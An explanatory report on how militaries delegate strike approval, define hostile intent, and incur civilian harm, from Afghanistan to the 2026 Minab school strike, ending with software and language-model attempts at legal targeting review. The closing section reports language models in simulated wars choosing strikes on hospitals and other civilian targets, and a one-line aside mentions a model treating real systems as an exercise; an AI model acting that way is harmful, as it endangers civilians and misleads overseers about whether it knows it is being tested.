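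|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-threat surface-to-air missile | Component commander | Attack with anything available if it threatens planned flights or soon will |
| 2 | Launcher loaded with a Nodong ballistic missile | Task force commander | Attack immediately if NATO forces or key infrastructure are within range |
| 3 | Launcher loaded with a Scud ballistic missile | Task force commander | Same as for the Nodong |
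| 4 | Threatening political leader | Supreme Allied Commander Europe | Limit the leader's control or capture the leader |
| 5 | Threatening military leader | Component commander | Kill only if detention is impossible |

The matrix also sets the applicable rules of engagement, the authorized level of collateral damage, the acceptable risk to friendly forces and who must help identify the target. Higher-priority targets do not always require a higher-ranking approver. A component commander can approve an attack on the most urgent target, while an attack on the political leader, who ranks fourth in priority, needs approval from the alliance's top general. Presumably this is because a mistake about a head of government would have consequences far beyond the battlefield, whereas the main danger with an anti-aircraft missile is acting too late.

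The United States calls a target "sensitive" when the decision to attack it is referred to the secretary of defense or the president. The reasons include high expected collateral damage, diplomatic trouble (for example, near a neighboring country's border), environmental contamination and a hostile public reaction. A target can be both sensitive and time-sensitive. The Joint Chiefs give the example of a ballistic missile site where the expected collateral damage exceeds the limit in the rules of engagement. A junior officer can't approve the attack just because it is urgent, so a very senior person has to decide quickly.

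In Europe, ministers and senior officials still keep some decisions on very sensitive targets for themselves, according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026). When civilians are at risk, staff must quantify and reduce that risk, and then someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk must do so.

### Casualty thresholds

For some years, the United States tied the authority to approve a strike to a number called the non-combatant and civilian casualty cutoff value. Just Security gives the example of a strike that might kill two civilians. If this harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage, the rules of engagement might require approval from a one-star general, while a lower-ranking targeting team could approve a strike with a lower estimate of civilian deaths.

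The campaign against Islamic State is a public example. In Military Times's *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), six anonymous defense officials described a sliding scale of allowable civilian casualties based on the target's value and location. Since the previous fall, the Pentagon had also given Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, the campaign's commander, more authority to approve strikes that could kill civilians. Riskier strikes had previously needed approval from his higher headquarters, US Central Command, and fleeting targets could escape while the staff waited for an answer. A coalition spokesman, Colonel Steve Warren, confirmed the move and called it "incremental", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*. MacFarland's deputy could also approve these strikes.

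The Pentagon removed the cutoff values from its doctrine in 2018, as Defense Daily reported. According to Just Security, however, who can authorize an attack still depends on the level of civilian casualties tolerated, which is now in each operation's rules of engagement.

A threshold of this kind determines who must consider a strike, but it can easily be mistaken for a permitted amount of harm. NATO's doctrine explicitly requires commanders to judge whether the harm would be excessive, even when it falls within their approved level.

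There is a good argument for letting a local commander authorize the attack. The commander may understand the situation better than a distant headquarters, and delay can also do harm if the launcher is about to fire on a town. But the commander also has a more immediate stake in the attack, and headquarters loses its chance to object.

A large war makes delegation harder to avoid. Tollast and colleagues contrast counterterrorism, with perhaps a few dynamic targets a day, with industrial warfare, where targets may number in the hundreds. Just Security cautions that many of the protective procedures it describes come from counterinsurgency and would be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength.

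### Stating the acceptable risk in advance

Delegation works poorly if subordinates have to guess what their commander would accept. The Joint Chiefs therefore ask commanders to explain their tolerance for risk clearly enough that others can apply it when there is no time to consult them. The Air Force wants commanders to assess the risk early, decide how much is acceptable and tell their subordinates. If the joint commander has not said how much risk is acceptable for time-sensitive targets, the air commander should ask.

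The main risks of an unplanned attack are hitting civilians or friendly troops, exposing an aircrew to defenses that nobody has had time to study, and taking aircraft away from other missions. Commanders have to weigh these risks against the danger of leaving the target alone, and they can reasonably reach different answers in different operations. The Joint Chiefs suggest that in a major war, a commander might accept more danger to civilians to destroy weapons of mass destruction quickly, while a limited operation may call for slower and more careful coordination.

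Settling this beforehand also takes some of the decision away from people who have just found a target and want to attack it. It gives them a standard, and a superior can later check what they did against it. But the guidance has to be selective. NATO limits the number of categories of time-sensitive target because the priorities mean little if too many targets are urgent.

### The self-defense route

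A patrol under fire may not have time for even the shortened process. NATO treats self-defense as separate from its targeting procedures, which do not limit a soldier's right to use necessary and proportional force against an actual or imminent attack. "Proportional" here means proportional to the threat, which is a different test from weighing civilian harm against military advantage. NATO also recognizes combat engagement, which does not depend on self-defense. In combat engagement, troops pursue their mission under the rules of engagement when events move too fast for deliberate or dynamic targeting.

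In *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, Huntley (2022), a former Navy lawyer who advised special operations task forces, instead describes self-defense as a justification for a strike, not a separate category of targeting. On this view, a self-defense strike is a dynamic strike with fewer restrictions. Both accounts agree that self-defense strikes are faster.

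The most important change in an unplanned attack is that the highest-ranking person on the ground may be able to call in a strike that would otherwise need a general's approval. The strike often goes ahead without a formal collateral damage estimate, though someone with special training, such as the controller directing the aircraft, may make a quicker, less rigorous estimate in the field. A military lawyer is usually present in the operations center that coordinates the aircraft, but not with the troops. In narrow circumstances, the need to defend friendly forces can override the no-strike list.

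These exceptions are reasonable when soldiers are pinned down and waiting for approval could kill them, but harder to justify when the troops could safely leave. US and British planners told Human Rights Watch that troops who ran into insurgents in Afghanistan usually had instructions to withdraw without an airstrike if civilians might be at risk (*Airstrikes*, 2008). Human Rights Watch found cases that did not fit this account, including strikes during the pursuit of insurgents. Just Security points out that an army that always withdraws cannot defeat an enemy entrenched in a city.

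US forces need extra permission to defend a partner's troops. The secretary of defense or the president must first authorize this collective self-defense, and commanders then receive the authority through the rules of engagement. Huntley notes that in Syria, many strikes under this authority supported partner units with no Americans present to check the units' information.

### What counts as hostile intent

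US forces can use the self-defense route against someone who commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent. A hostile act, such as shooting, is usually easy to recognize, but judging hostile intent requires predicting what someone will do. The scope of the route therefore depends heavily on how the rules define hostile intent.

Human Rights Watch reported in 2008 that NATO and the United States were using different definitions of hostile intent in Afghanistan. NATO defined it as "manifest and overwhelming force", and the United States as "the threat of the imminent use of force". A US Army general who asked for anonymity had told the organization about the definitions the previous year, adding that "imminent does not have to mean instantaneous". NATO and the United States followed the same rules of engagement on offensive operations, but on the defensive, US troops could call in airstrikes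 where their allies could not, even when the US troops were serving under NATO command.

A senior US commander defended the broader definition because it gave the commander on the ground flexibility within the law. This is a serious argument, since a patrol that must wait for a car bomb to explode cannot usefully defend itself. The commander also said that NATO's definition had "no teeth" because each country applied its own standard, so the two definitions may have differed less in practice than on paper. Human Rights Watch objected that many Afghan civilians carried weapons and insurgents wore no uniform, so soldiers acting on a broad definition were likely to mistake civilians for insurgents.

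A broad definition of hostile intent can also reduce the review a strike receives. Suppose a car carrying four armed men is driving toward a US position several miles away. If the troops treat the car as a target of opportunity, the staff must identify it, validate it, prepare a collateral damage estimate and get approval from whoever holds engagement authority. If the troops decide on the same evidence that the men show hostile intent, the senior soldier present may be able to approve the strike on a field estimate. The unit that wants the strike has considerable influence over which description applies, and a broader definition lets it choose the faster process more often. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, writes that certain US units relied excessively on claims of hostile intent and thereby avoided limits that senior officials had imposed.

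Huntley discusses a similar case, raised by a former officer who told *The New York Times* that under a broad reading of hostile intent, even a car miles from friendly forces could become a target. From his own experience, Huntley thought such a strike would need more evidence, such as the car having left a known bomb factory or an intercepted conversation showing that the people inside were on their way to an attack. He found it useful to ask staff for "specific and articulable facts" showing hostile intent. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*, which he cites, requires a reasonable belief that an attack is imminent, based on all the facts known at the time.

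These questions narrow the definition in practice only if someone asks them. Huntley warns that a lawyer called in moments before the strike can give little useful advice. The commander may also be under fire, with no time for a discussion.

### The duties that remain

NATO's diagram of the different kinds of engagement shows the law of armed conflict covering only part of self-defense. Belgium entered a formal reservation, saying the law still applies in self-defense and the diagram should show this. Huntley takes the same position for US forces. A commander who may skip the formal damage estimate must still comply with proportionality and take feasible precautions. The ban on attacking civilians and the duty to cancel or suspend an attack also still apply, however little time there is.

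A shortage of time can limit how much verification and which other precautions are feasible. A crew with three minutes may be unable to bring in a second drone, fetch a smaller bomb or give a warning. The crew must still use the information and weapons it has as carefully as it can.

This flexibility leaves some hard cases. A US military lawyer told Human Rights Watch that American planes had dropped bombs on compounds without knowing for certain who was inside. Human Rights Watch did not consider such attacks unlawful in themselves if the troops had identified a valid military target, but it doubted that the troops had always taken every feasible precaution. It also described surprise encounters that turned into battles lasting hours or days, with airstrikes supporting small numbers of troops. Precautions that are impossible in the first few minutes of a fight, such as bringing in more troops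 or finding out where the civilians are, may well be feasible by the second day.

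## Civilian harm in planned and unplanned strikes

If a fuller review protects civilians, planned strikes should kill fewer of them than strikes that staff approve within minutes. The most direct public comparison comes from Afghanistan, where American and NATO aircraft carried out both kinds of strike in the same war.

### Afghanistan, 2006 to 2008

Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* is based on a database of every reported airstrike in Afghanistan from November 2005 to July 2008. The researchers took the strikes from daily summaries issued by the US air command for the region. They got information on deaths from the United Nations mission, the Afghan human rights commission, a security office for aid groups, hospitals and the press. They also did fieldwork and interviewed Afghan, American and NATO officials.

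| Period | Airstrikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed | Planned strikes that harmed civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 | 116 | Possibly one or more |
| 2007 | 22 | 321 | Apparently one |
| January to July 2008 | 12 | At least 119 | Apparently none |

Both known planned cases are uncertain. In June 2007, an attack on a religious school in Paktika province killed seven civilians, but it does not appear in the air command's summaries, and some military sources thought a ground-launched rocket had hit the school. In December 2006, a bomb killed four people in a house, and Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the strike was planned. Even if both were planned airstrikes, they account for only 11 of roughly 550 deaths.

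The difference in deaths is large, but working out how much more dangerous an unplanned strike was would also require the number of strikes of each kind. The figures for 2008 are less reliable than the others because several of the usual sources had not finished their inquiries and the researchers relied mainly on the aid groups' security office and the press.

The preparation probably helped. Before a planned strike, staff watched the area for hours or days to learn who lived there and when they came and went, which the military calls a pattern of life analysis. The pilot also had to see the target and could call off the attack if civilians appeared. In an unplanned strike, the controller's quick field estimate was often one of the few checks.

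But unplanned strikes also happen in harder conditions. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that many of these battles began because the troops had poor intelligence about where the insurgents were, or because the insurgents had set an ambush. Small, lightly armed special operations teams often needed bombs quickly to survive. Planners can reject a target when too many people live nearby, while a patrol can't choose where it is ambushed. Rejecting such targets is a benefit of review, but the ambush would have endangered civilians under any procedure.

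A change in tactics in July 2007 provides a second comparison, which partly avoids this problem. After public anger and complaints from President Hamid Karzai, NATO and the United States said they would use smaller munitions, delay attacks that might harm civilians and leave house searches to the Afghan army. Airstrikes killed 49 civilians in the last five months of 2007, far fewer than earlier in the year, although the tonnage of bombs rose. The season probably doesn't explain the drop in deaths, since more than half of the 2006 deaths came in the second half of the year.

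Deaths rose again in 2008 as the bombing intensified. In June and July alone, the United States dropped about as much ordnance as in all of 2006. One strike in July killed 47 people at a wedding, apparently because the attackers mistook them for insurgents. Human Rights Watch concludes only that the new tactics "may have had some impact", which seems right. None of the announced changes required a more senior officer to approve a strike.

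### The "near certainty" standard in Pakistan

The Obama administration's "near certainty" rule replaced a "reasonable certainty" standard, which allowed strikes that might kill some civilians. The new rule required near certainty that no civilians would be hurt and near certainty about the target's identity. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible.

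*Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) estimated the effect in Pakistan using strike records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, taking the midpoint where the Bureau gave a range of deaths. It compared the periods before and after July 2011 because officials told the researchers that the administration had begun applying the policy about two years before President Obama announced it in May 2013.

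| | Before July 2011 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drone strikes | 263 | 167 |
| Civilians killed | 607 | 90 |
| Average civilian deaths per month | 11.9 | 1.7 |
| Average share of the dead who were combatants | 69% | 95% |

Civilian deaths per strike fell from about 2.3 before the change to 0.5 after it, so a fall in the number of strikes cannot explain most of the improvement. But deaths might have been falling anyway, so Raman and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one trend line to the months before the change and another to the months after it, then measures the gap between them at the changeover. The gap was a drop of about 12 civilian deaths a month, or about two per strike. They estimated from a simulation that the policy had prevented 320 civilian deaths.

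The size of the effect is much less certain than this suggests. The monthly estimate has a p-value of 0.03 in one version, meaning a gap this large would appear about 3% of the time if nothing had changed. A more cautious calculation gives 0.07. When the researchers widened the window to four years, the estimate fell to 8.5 deaths a month and the cautious p-value rose to 0.14. They also found no significant break when they looked at individual strikes instead of monthly totals.

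The choice of July 2011 is another weakness. The researchers confirmed the date partly by searching the casualty data for the point where the trend broke, which tends to make a break look more significant than it is. Anything else that changed that summer could also have contributed. For example, American commandos had killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in May, which badly damaged US-Pakistani relations. However, the researchers found no similar break in the number of strikes or in combatant deaths, which makes some rival explanations less likely.

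The policy probably saved lives, since civilian harm per strike fell steeply and there is a plausible mechanism. But the study cannot separate the effect of better evidence from the effect of more senior approval, because several things changed at once. Staff had to identify a particular person, whereas before, behavior that looked like a militant's could be enough. Commanders paid closer attention to collateral damage estimates, lawyers examined cases more closely, and officials added policy checks before the final approval.

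### Delegation in the war against Islamic State

The campaign against Islamic State comes closer to testing the effect of approval level, because the Pentagon passed engagement authority down to the local commander during the war. The coalition's spokesman told Military Times (2016) that the most dangerous strikes might still need approval from Central Command. Civilian deaths later rose, particularly during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa.

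In December 2017, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a study of civilian casualties from American air and artillery strikes between 2015 and 2017. The study covered the Middle East, Afghanistan and Africa, and focused on three operations, including the one against Islamic State, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on Civilian Casualty Policy* (2019). Researchers at the National Defense University compiled the study, and the Pentagon released a redacted version in February 2019. The Soufan Center's *Civilian Casualties and the Struggle for Transparency* (2019) reports that the researchers concluded that delegating engagement authority had not been a major factor in the increase in civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria.

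This finding deserves less weight than its official source might suggest. Two outside advisers to the study pointed out in Just Security that, according to a footnote, the study did not try to explain why casualties rose. Without trying to explain the increase, it probably could not rule out a major cause. The Pentagon also redacted the study's whole section on cities, where much of the fighting took place.

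The study's main conclusion about mistaken identity was that the procedures for positive identification did not increase the risk to civilians. Two members of the study team disagreed, partly because the study relied on interviews, and people who had mistaken a civilian for a fighter would not know that they had done so. The same problem could affect the finding on delegation. If a local commander approved an attack on a family and the staff recorded the dead as fighters, the case would not count against delegation.

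The official count may have missed many such cases. By January 2019, the Pentagon had acknowledged 1,190 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria since 2014, while Airwars, a monitoring group in London, counted at least 7,200. Delegation may not have increased civilian harm, but a study with this much missing data could easily have missed an effect.

### Kabul, August 2021

On August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a family's courtyard. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker, but the strike team believed he was preparing another attack. The missile killed him and nine of his relatives, seven of them children, according to ProPublica's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026).

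The strike was unplanned, and the military treated it as self-defense, but the team had watched the car for about eight hours, which is within the range for a planned strike in Afghanistan. The team had intelligence that an attacker might use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. After picking out this one, they interpreted the driver's errands as preparations for a bombing.

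The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, investigated the strike and attributed it to execution errors combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch, but Said thought an observer could easily have missed the child in real time. He found no violation of the law of war.

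Said recommended better communication within the strike team and with those supporting it, and a procedure for challenging the team's assumptions. This seems a better remedy than a longer watch alone, because watching another eight hours of errands might only have made the team more confident. Someone who has not spent the day following a car may more easily see that it is an ordinary car. Similarly, in Anthropic's experiment with Mythos 5, fresh copies of the model usually recognized real systems that the original had treated as part of an exercise.

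### A strike cell in Syria

*The New York Times* reported in November 2021 that some officials overseeing the air war had come to believe that a special operations unit in Syria routinely claimed self-defense to avoid the ordinary checks. An Air Force officer who had reviewed the unit's strikes told the newspaper that by late 2018 the unit was claiming self-defense in about 80% of them. Its soldiers mainly advised Syrian partner forces and usually stayed well behind the front line.

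In March 2019, the unit called in an attack near the town of Baghuz, where Islamic State was making its last stand. The newspaper found that the strike had killed dozens of civilians and that people within the Defense Department had tried to conceal the extent of the harm, as Human Rights Watch (2022) recounts. An earlier military investigation had cleared the unit. A military spokesman told Task & Purpose that the investigator found that the strike was legitimate self-defense in support of Syrian partners under fire, and that adequate steps had been taken to rule out civilians being present. The investigator also considered the attack proportional because no smaller munitions were available.

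That last reason rests on a confusion between two rules. Having no smaller bomb can excuse an attacker from the precaution of using one, but it does not make excessive harm proportionate. The investigator also recommended using high-definition video for similar strikes and coordinating with any other surveillance aircraft in the area, which suggests that the unit may have relied on poor surveillance when better was available.

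A second Pentagon review, which ended in May 2022, found that the commander had followed the rules for defensive strikes and had not violated the law of war. According to The Washington Times (2022), the reviewers also rejected the allegation of a cover-up and said that the commander had relied on incomplete and inaccurate data "through no fault of his own". Human Rights Watch criticized the investigative process and called on the military to publish the whole review.

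Whether the unit abused self-defense claims therefore remains contested. But even if the Pentagon is right about the commander, its reviewers accepted that he had authorized the attack based on inaccurate information. A unit that uses a faster route for most of its strikes has less opportunity to catch such errors.

### Why the same mistakes recur

Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, argue that the American military too readily treats civilian deaths as isolated and unavoidable accidents, when many result from faults that have caused deaths before. If nobody has to answer for a mistake, the institution has little reason to correct the fault behind it, and the next strike team faces the same problem.

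Khan had earlier obtained more than 1,300 of the military's assessments of reported civilian deaths for The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021). None recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works closely with the Pentagon, also wrote about the battle for Raqqa that military leaders had too often dismissed reports of civilian casualties and had rarely learned from strikes that went wrong.

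Accountability does not require punishment, and punishing honest errors could encourage people to hide them. When Admiral Frank Bradley led the Joint Special Operations Command, he ordered detailed reviews of strikes that had harmed civilians and used the findings to require changes. Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist who worked with Bradley's staff on civilian protection, told ProPublica that his colleagues had considered Bradley a model. Bryant also said that every command's first reaction was to deny that it had killed civilians, which makes learning difficult.

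### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The Kabul strike helped persuade the Pentagon to create a permanent program, Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, in 2022. The program grew to about 200 people, including specialists who worked alongside targeting teams. They were supposed to map where civilians lived and moved, keep the no-strike list current, and investigate harm after an attack. Critics argued that the law and existing procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate.

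The program shrank after Pete Hegseth became defense secretary in January 2025. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of it was gone by March 2026. At Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, the team went from ten people to one, though the command refilled a few posts for the war with Iran. The Intercept (2026) reported that the program's main center fell from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and that the Pentagon scrapped a database of civilian harm records. By then the Army had folded the center into its policy offices, according to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025).

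Congress required the center by law, so the program has not formally ended. In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general described the civilian protection work as largely "inactive", ProPublica reported. A month earlier, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, had proposed restarting it. The Advocate reported that Central Command's leaders had also defended the work, telling Hegseth's staff that it "enhanced our precision and accuracy".

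By March 2025, Hegseth had also allowed commanders to authorize strikes without going to higher officials, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). This removed layers of approval that the Biden administration had imposed and that some military leaders considered slow. Current and former officials told ProPublica that the Trump administration had also broadened the categories of permissible targets.

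American forces then carried out many more strikes. In Somalia, monitors recorded 21 in 2024 and at least 125 in the first year of President Trump's second term. In Yemen, a strike on a migrant detention center in April 2025 killed at least 61 people. The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). That figure excludes everyone killed in the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

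It is hard to attribute these deaths to the lower approval level because the number of strikes, the permitted targets and the size of the protection staff all changed at around the same time. Some officials told ProPublica in March 2026 that the full program would almost certainly have reduced the harm. Current and former members of the program later took a more defensible view, telling ProPublica that nobody could know whether a stronger team would have prevented the deaths in Yemen and Iran.

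### The Minab school

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Trump initially blamed Iran, but investigators outside the government soon identified American Tomahawk cruise missiles from video and fragments. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'* cites a *New York Times* report that a preliminary military inquiry also found the United States responsible.

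The available evidence indicates that the school was a planned target. ProPublica reported that officials familiar with the inquiry had told *The Washington Post* that the school was on an American target list and might have been mistaken for a military site. The preliminary inquiry found that Central Command officers had produced the strike coordinates from outdated data. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and its building had once been part of that base.

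The information needed to correct the mistake had been available for years. Maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013. Satellite images show separate entrances added between mid-2015 and early 2016 and an outdoor play area from 2017, according to an analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The failure was therefore in verifying the target. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the military's software for developing targets had repeatedly displayed warnings to recheck the old intelligence, and that staff had ignored them for "expediency". If this is correct, the error got past both target development and the later check that a target is still valid. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take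 all feasible precautions. The argument is strong, since looking at a recent satellite image would have endangered nobody.

A second check, against the no-strike list, may also have failed. ProPublica identified whether the school was on that list as a key question, and the answer is not publicly known. If the school was missing, the list had a serious gap, and if it was there, the staff either did not compare the two lists properly or disregarded the result.

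The military has been slow to explain the strike publicly. It had evidence almost immediately that the strike had hit the school site, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, but the command wanted further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers, an official said in a CNN report carried by KEYT. Lawmakers were still demanding the findings in mid-July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The account of the ignored warnings therefore rests on anonymous sources, though it fits the preliminary finding.

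The Minab attack suggests that planning alone does not protect civilians. In Afghanistan, planned strikes involved people watching the target and a pilot who could turn back. A cruise missile has no pilot to notice a playground, so the Minab attack depended much more on what the staff had checked before launch. Adding stages to a review does little good if every stage relies on the same old record.

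### Review, approval level and information

Advance review probably reduces harm when reviewers use the time to look at the target again, choose a smaller weapon or drop the target. The records from Afghanistan and Pakistan support this, although the comparisons are too rough to show how much harm review prevents.

There is much less evidence about the effect of the approver's rank. Even a senior officer willing to refuse attacks would have had no obvious reason to refuse a strike on a target listed in the file as a naval base. Requiring approval from someone more senior is most useful when people disagree about how much risk to accept, and less useful when everyone has the facts wrong.

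Poor information is the most consistent factor in the failures. In Kabul, Baghuz and Minab, the people who authorized the attack were wrong or badly informed about who was there. These cases are well known because they went badly, so they cannot show how often review catches such an error in time. Collecting more data does not necessarily solve the problem. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting program, had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. In Kabul the team had hours of video, and in Minab the staff reportedly had warnings on their screens. In both cases, somebody also needed the time and authority to delay the attack until the doubt was resolved.

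## Attempts to write targeting law into software

Some of the checks that reportedly failed before the Minab strike are simple enough to automate. Software can compare a target list with a no-strike list in seconds, and it can hold back a target with outdated intelligence until someone reviews it again. Researchers have also tried to automate harder parts of the review, including judging how much civilian harm is too much.

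### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an early system of this kind in the late 2000s with money from the US Army. His "ethical governor" sits between the part of an armed robot that proposes actions and the parts that carry them out. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe bounds. The governor ignores the robot's reasons for wanting to fire and puts each proposed attack through four tests:

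1. Is the robot certain enough about what the target is? The required certainty is fixed before the mission.
2. Would the attack break a prohibition in the law of war or the mission's rules of engagement? A single violation blocks it.
3. Do the rules of engagement require an attack on this kind of target? If not, the robot holds its fire.
4. Can the robot attack with acceptable harm? The governor starts with the most effective weapon and looks for the release point with the least expected harm that breaks no prohibition. If the harm is still too high for the target's importance, it tries a weaker weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not fire.

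When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the reason to the operator and to the robot's planning software, which can look for an alternative. The design combines a list of prohibitions with a list of permitted steps. The list of permitted steps is practical here because it covers only lethal actions, so the robot can still fly, watch and report freely.

Arkin's team tried the governor on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the target was rated two out of five for importance, and a table permitted "low"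 collateral damage at that rating. For a target rated five, the table permitted "high" collateral damage.

The team described the table's values as hypothetical, but any such table reduces proportionality to a fixed numerical rule, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow their own staff to use.

The two tests also applied different versions of the law. The governor blocked the first attack because the soldiers were near a cemetery, but it allowed an attack near a hospital as long as the bomb would not damage the building. Whoever turned each legal protection into code had to choose between "near" and "damaged". In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman lists variation in the meaning of words among the main obstacles to building machines that follow laws, along with the variety of the rules and the need to reason about a situation as a whole.

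A more serious weakness is that the governor relies on other systems to identify the target. Arkin's team openly assumed that robots would eventually do this accurately. If the governor had reviewed the Minab strike using a record that listed the school as part of a naval base, it would not have treated the school as protected.

### A review divided into modules

In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (2022), Kwik, Zurek and van Engers sketched a program that would take over all of a commander's targeting functions. They wanted to show how the legal tests in international humanitarian law, also called the law of war, could fit together in one program and what information each test would need. They did not build the program and made no claims about whether each part was feasible.

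| Part of the review | What the software does | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Lists the possible attacks and predicts their results, with probabilities | No set value |
| Scoring | Scores each result for military advantage, civilian lives and other values, then weights the scores by probability | Example results that people have scored by hand |
| Distinction between military and civilian targets | Has no module of its own | Not specified |
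| Treaty check | Removes attacks that a weapons treaty forbids | The treaty requirements |
| Goal check | Removes attacks that would achieve too little | The commander's minimum scores |
| Proportionality | Removes attacks if harm ÷ advantage is greater than *p* | The threshold *p* |
| Harm reduction | Keeps the attack with the lowest harm ÷ advantage | No further value |
| Choice between similar targets | Keeps the target whose attack would do less harm | How close two advantages must be to count as similar |
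| Final ranking | Orders the remaining attacks by military advantage | No further value |

Kwik and colleagues would use neural networks, which are hard to inspect, for the first two rows and explicit rules for the legal tests. They reason that the law does not prescribe how a commander must estimate advantage and harm, so those estimates can be less transparent. But the rules would then only partly explain a decision. An investigator could see that the harm score was 3 and the limit was 4, but not why the score was 3.

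The scoring also leaves unsolved the problem of how to compare military advantage with civilian lives. The people who score the examples must make that comparison long before the attack, knowing nothing about the particular warehouse or the houses across the street. Kwik and colleagues do not specify who would choose *p*, which determines what counts as excessive.

The tests can also interfere with each other. Suppose one attack offers an advantage of 2 with no civilian harm, and another offers an advantage of 10 with a harm of 1. The harm-reduction module keeps only the first attack, because its ratio of harm to advantage is zero. The goal check keeps only the second, because the commander requires an advantage of at least 5. An attack has to pass every test, so the program would reject both, even though the second may be lawful. Running the goal check first would fix this.

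Choosing attacks by this ratio can also lead to the deadlier option. An attack with an advantage of 100 and a harm of 8 has a ratio of 0.08, while an attack with an advantage of 10 and a harm of 1 has a ratio of 0.1. The program would discard the second attack, though it is less harmful and the law would allow a commander to choose it.

The most important missing module is one for distinction. Without it, the software applies the later tests as if every attack on the list were aimed at a lawful target, just as the strike team in Kabul assumed the white Toyota was one. Kwik and colleagues include distinction among the legal tests, but they concede that telling fighters from civilians may still be very difficult for a machine. They expect easier tasks, such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones, to become feasible sooner.

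### Language models in simulated wars

Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about the law of war, so they might be able to apply its rules without anyone turning those rules into formulas. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three models in 90 simulated crises, 30 for each model. In each simulation, copies of one model played six countries over 14 turns of an air conflict set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each country could take three actions per turn from a menu of 30, which included five kinds of strike on military targets, five on civilian targets and five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations.

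Drinkall counted the civilian and dual-use strikes and gave each a fixed number of expected deaths based on three real attacks of the same kind. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths, for example, and a strike on a hospital as 210.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% interval) | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | Expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 |
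|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | About two-thirds | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | About one-third | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | About one-sixth | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

The deaths in the last two columns are averages over civilian and dual-use strikes only. LLaMA-3.1 also did worst on a fourth measure, the deadliest single strike in each simulation. The region made little difference to how often the models chose civilian targets.

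Strikes on civilian targets were a small share of the up to 252 actions that six countries could take in a simulation, but each was a choice to attack something like a hospital or a refugee camp. Expected deaths per strike rose over time for all three models. This is worrying for anyone who wants a model to advise throughout a long crisis, though some of the rise may reflect retaliation, because the countries had already been bombing each other by the later turns.

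Drinkall warns that the menu may have encouraged aggression, since half of its options were strikes. The study also had no human players, so it shows that the models differed under the same conditions but not whether any of them would do better or worse than a military staff.

A larger test followed in March 2026, when Li, Wang and colleagues published *WARBENCH*. They gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed, and asked each model to recommend a course of action. Three experts in military law wrote checklists, which three language models used to judge the answers.

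Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0% of the instances where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. Three large open-weight models scored between 75.6% and 82.2%. Three models small enough to run on a laptop scored between 31.0% and 38.5%, and sometimes recommended direct strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them. An armed drone that loses contact with headquarters might have to rely on a model of about this size. Compressing the small models to run faster lowered their compliance further, from 31.0% to 7.5% for Llama-3.2-3B.

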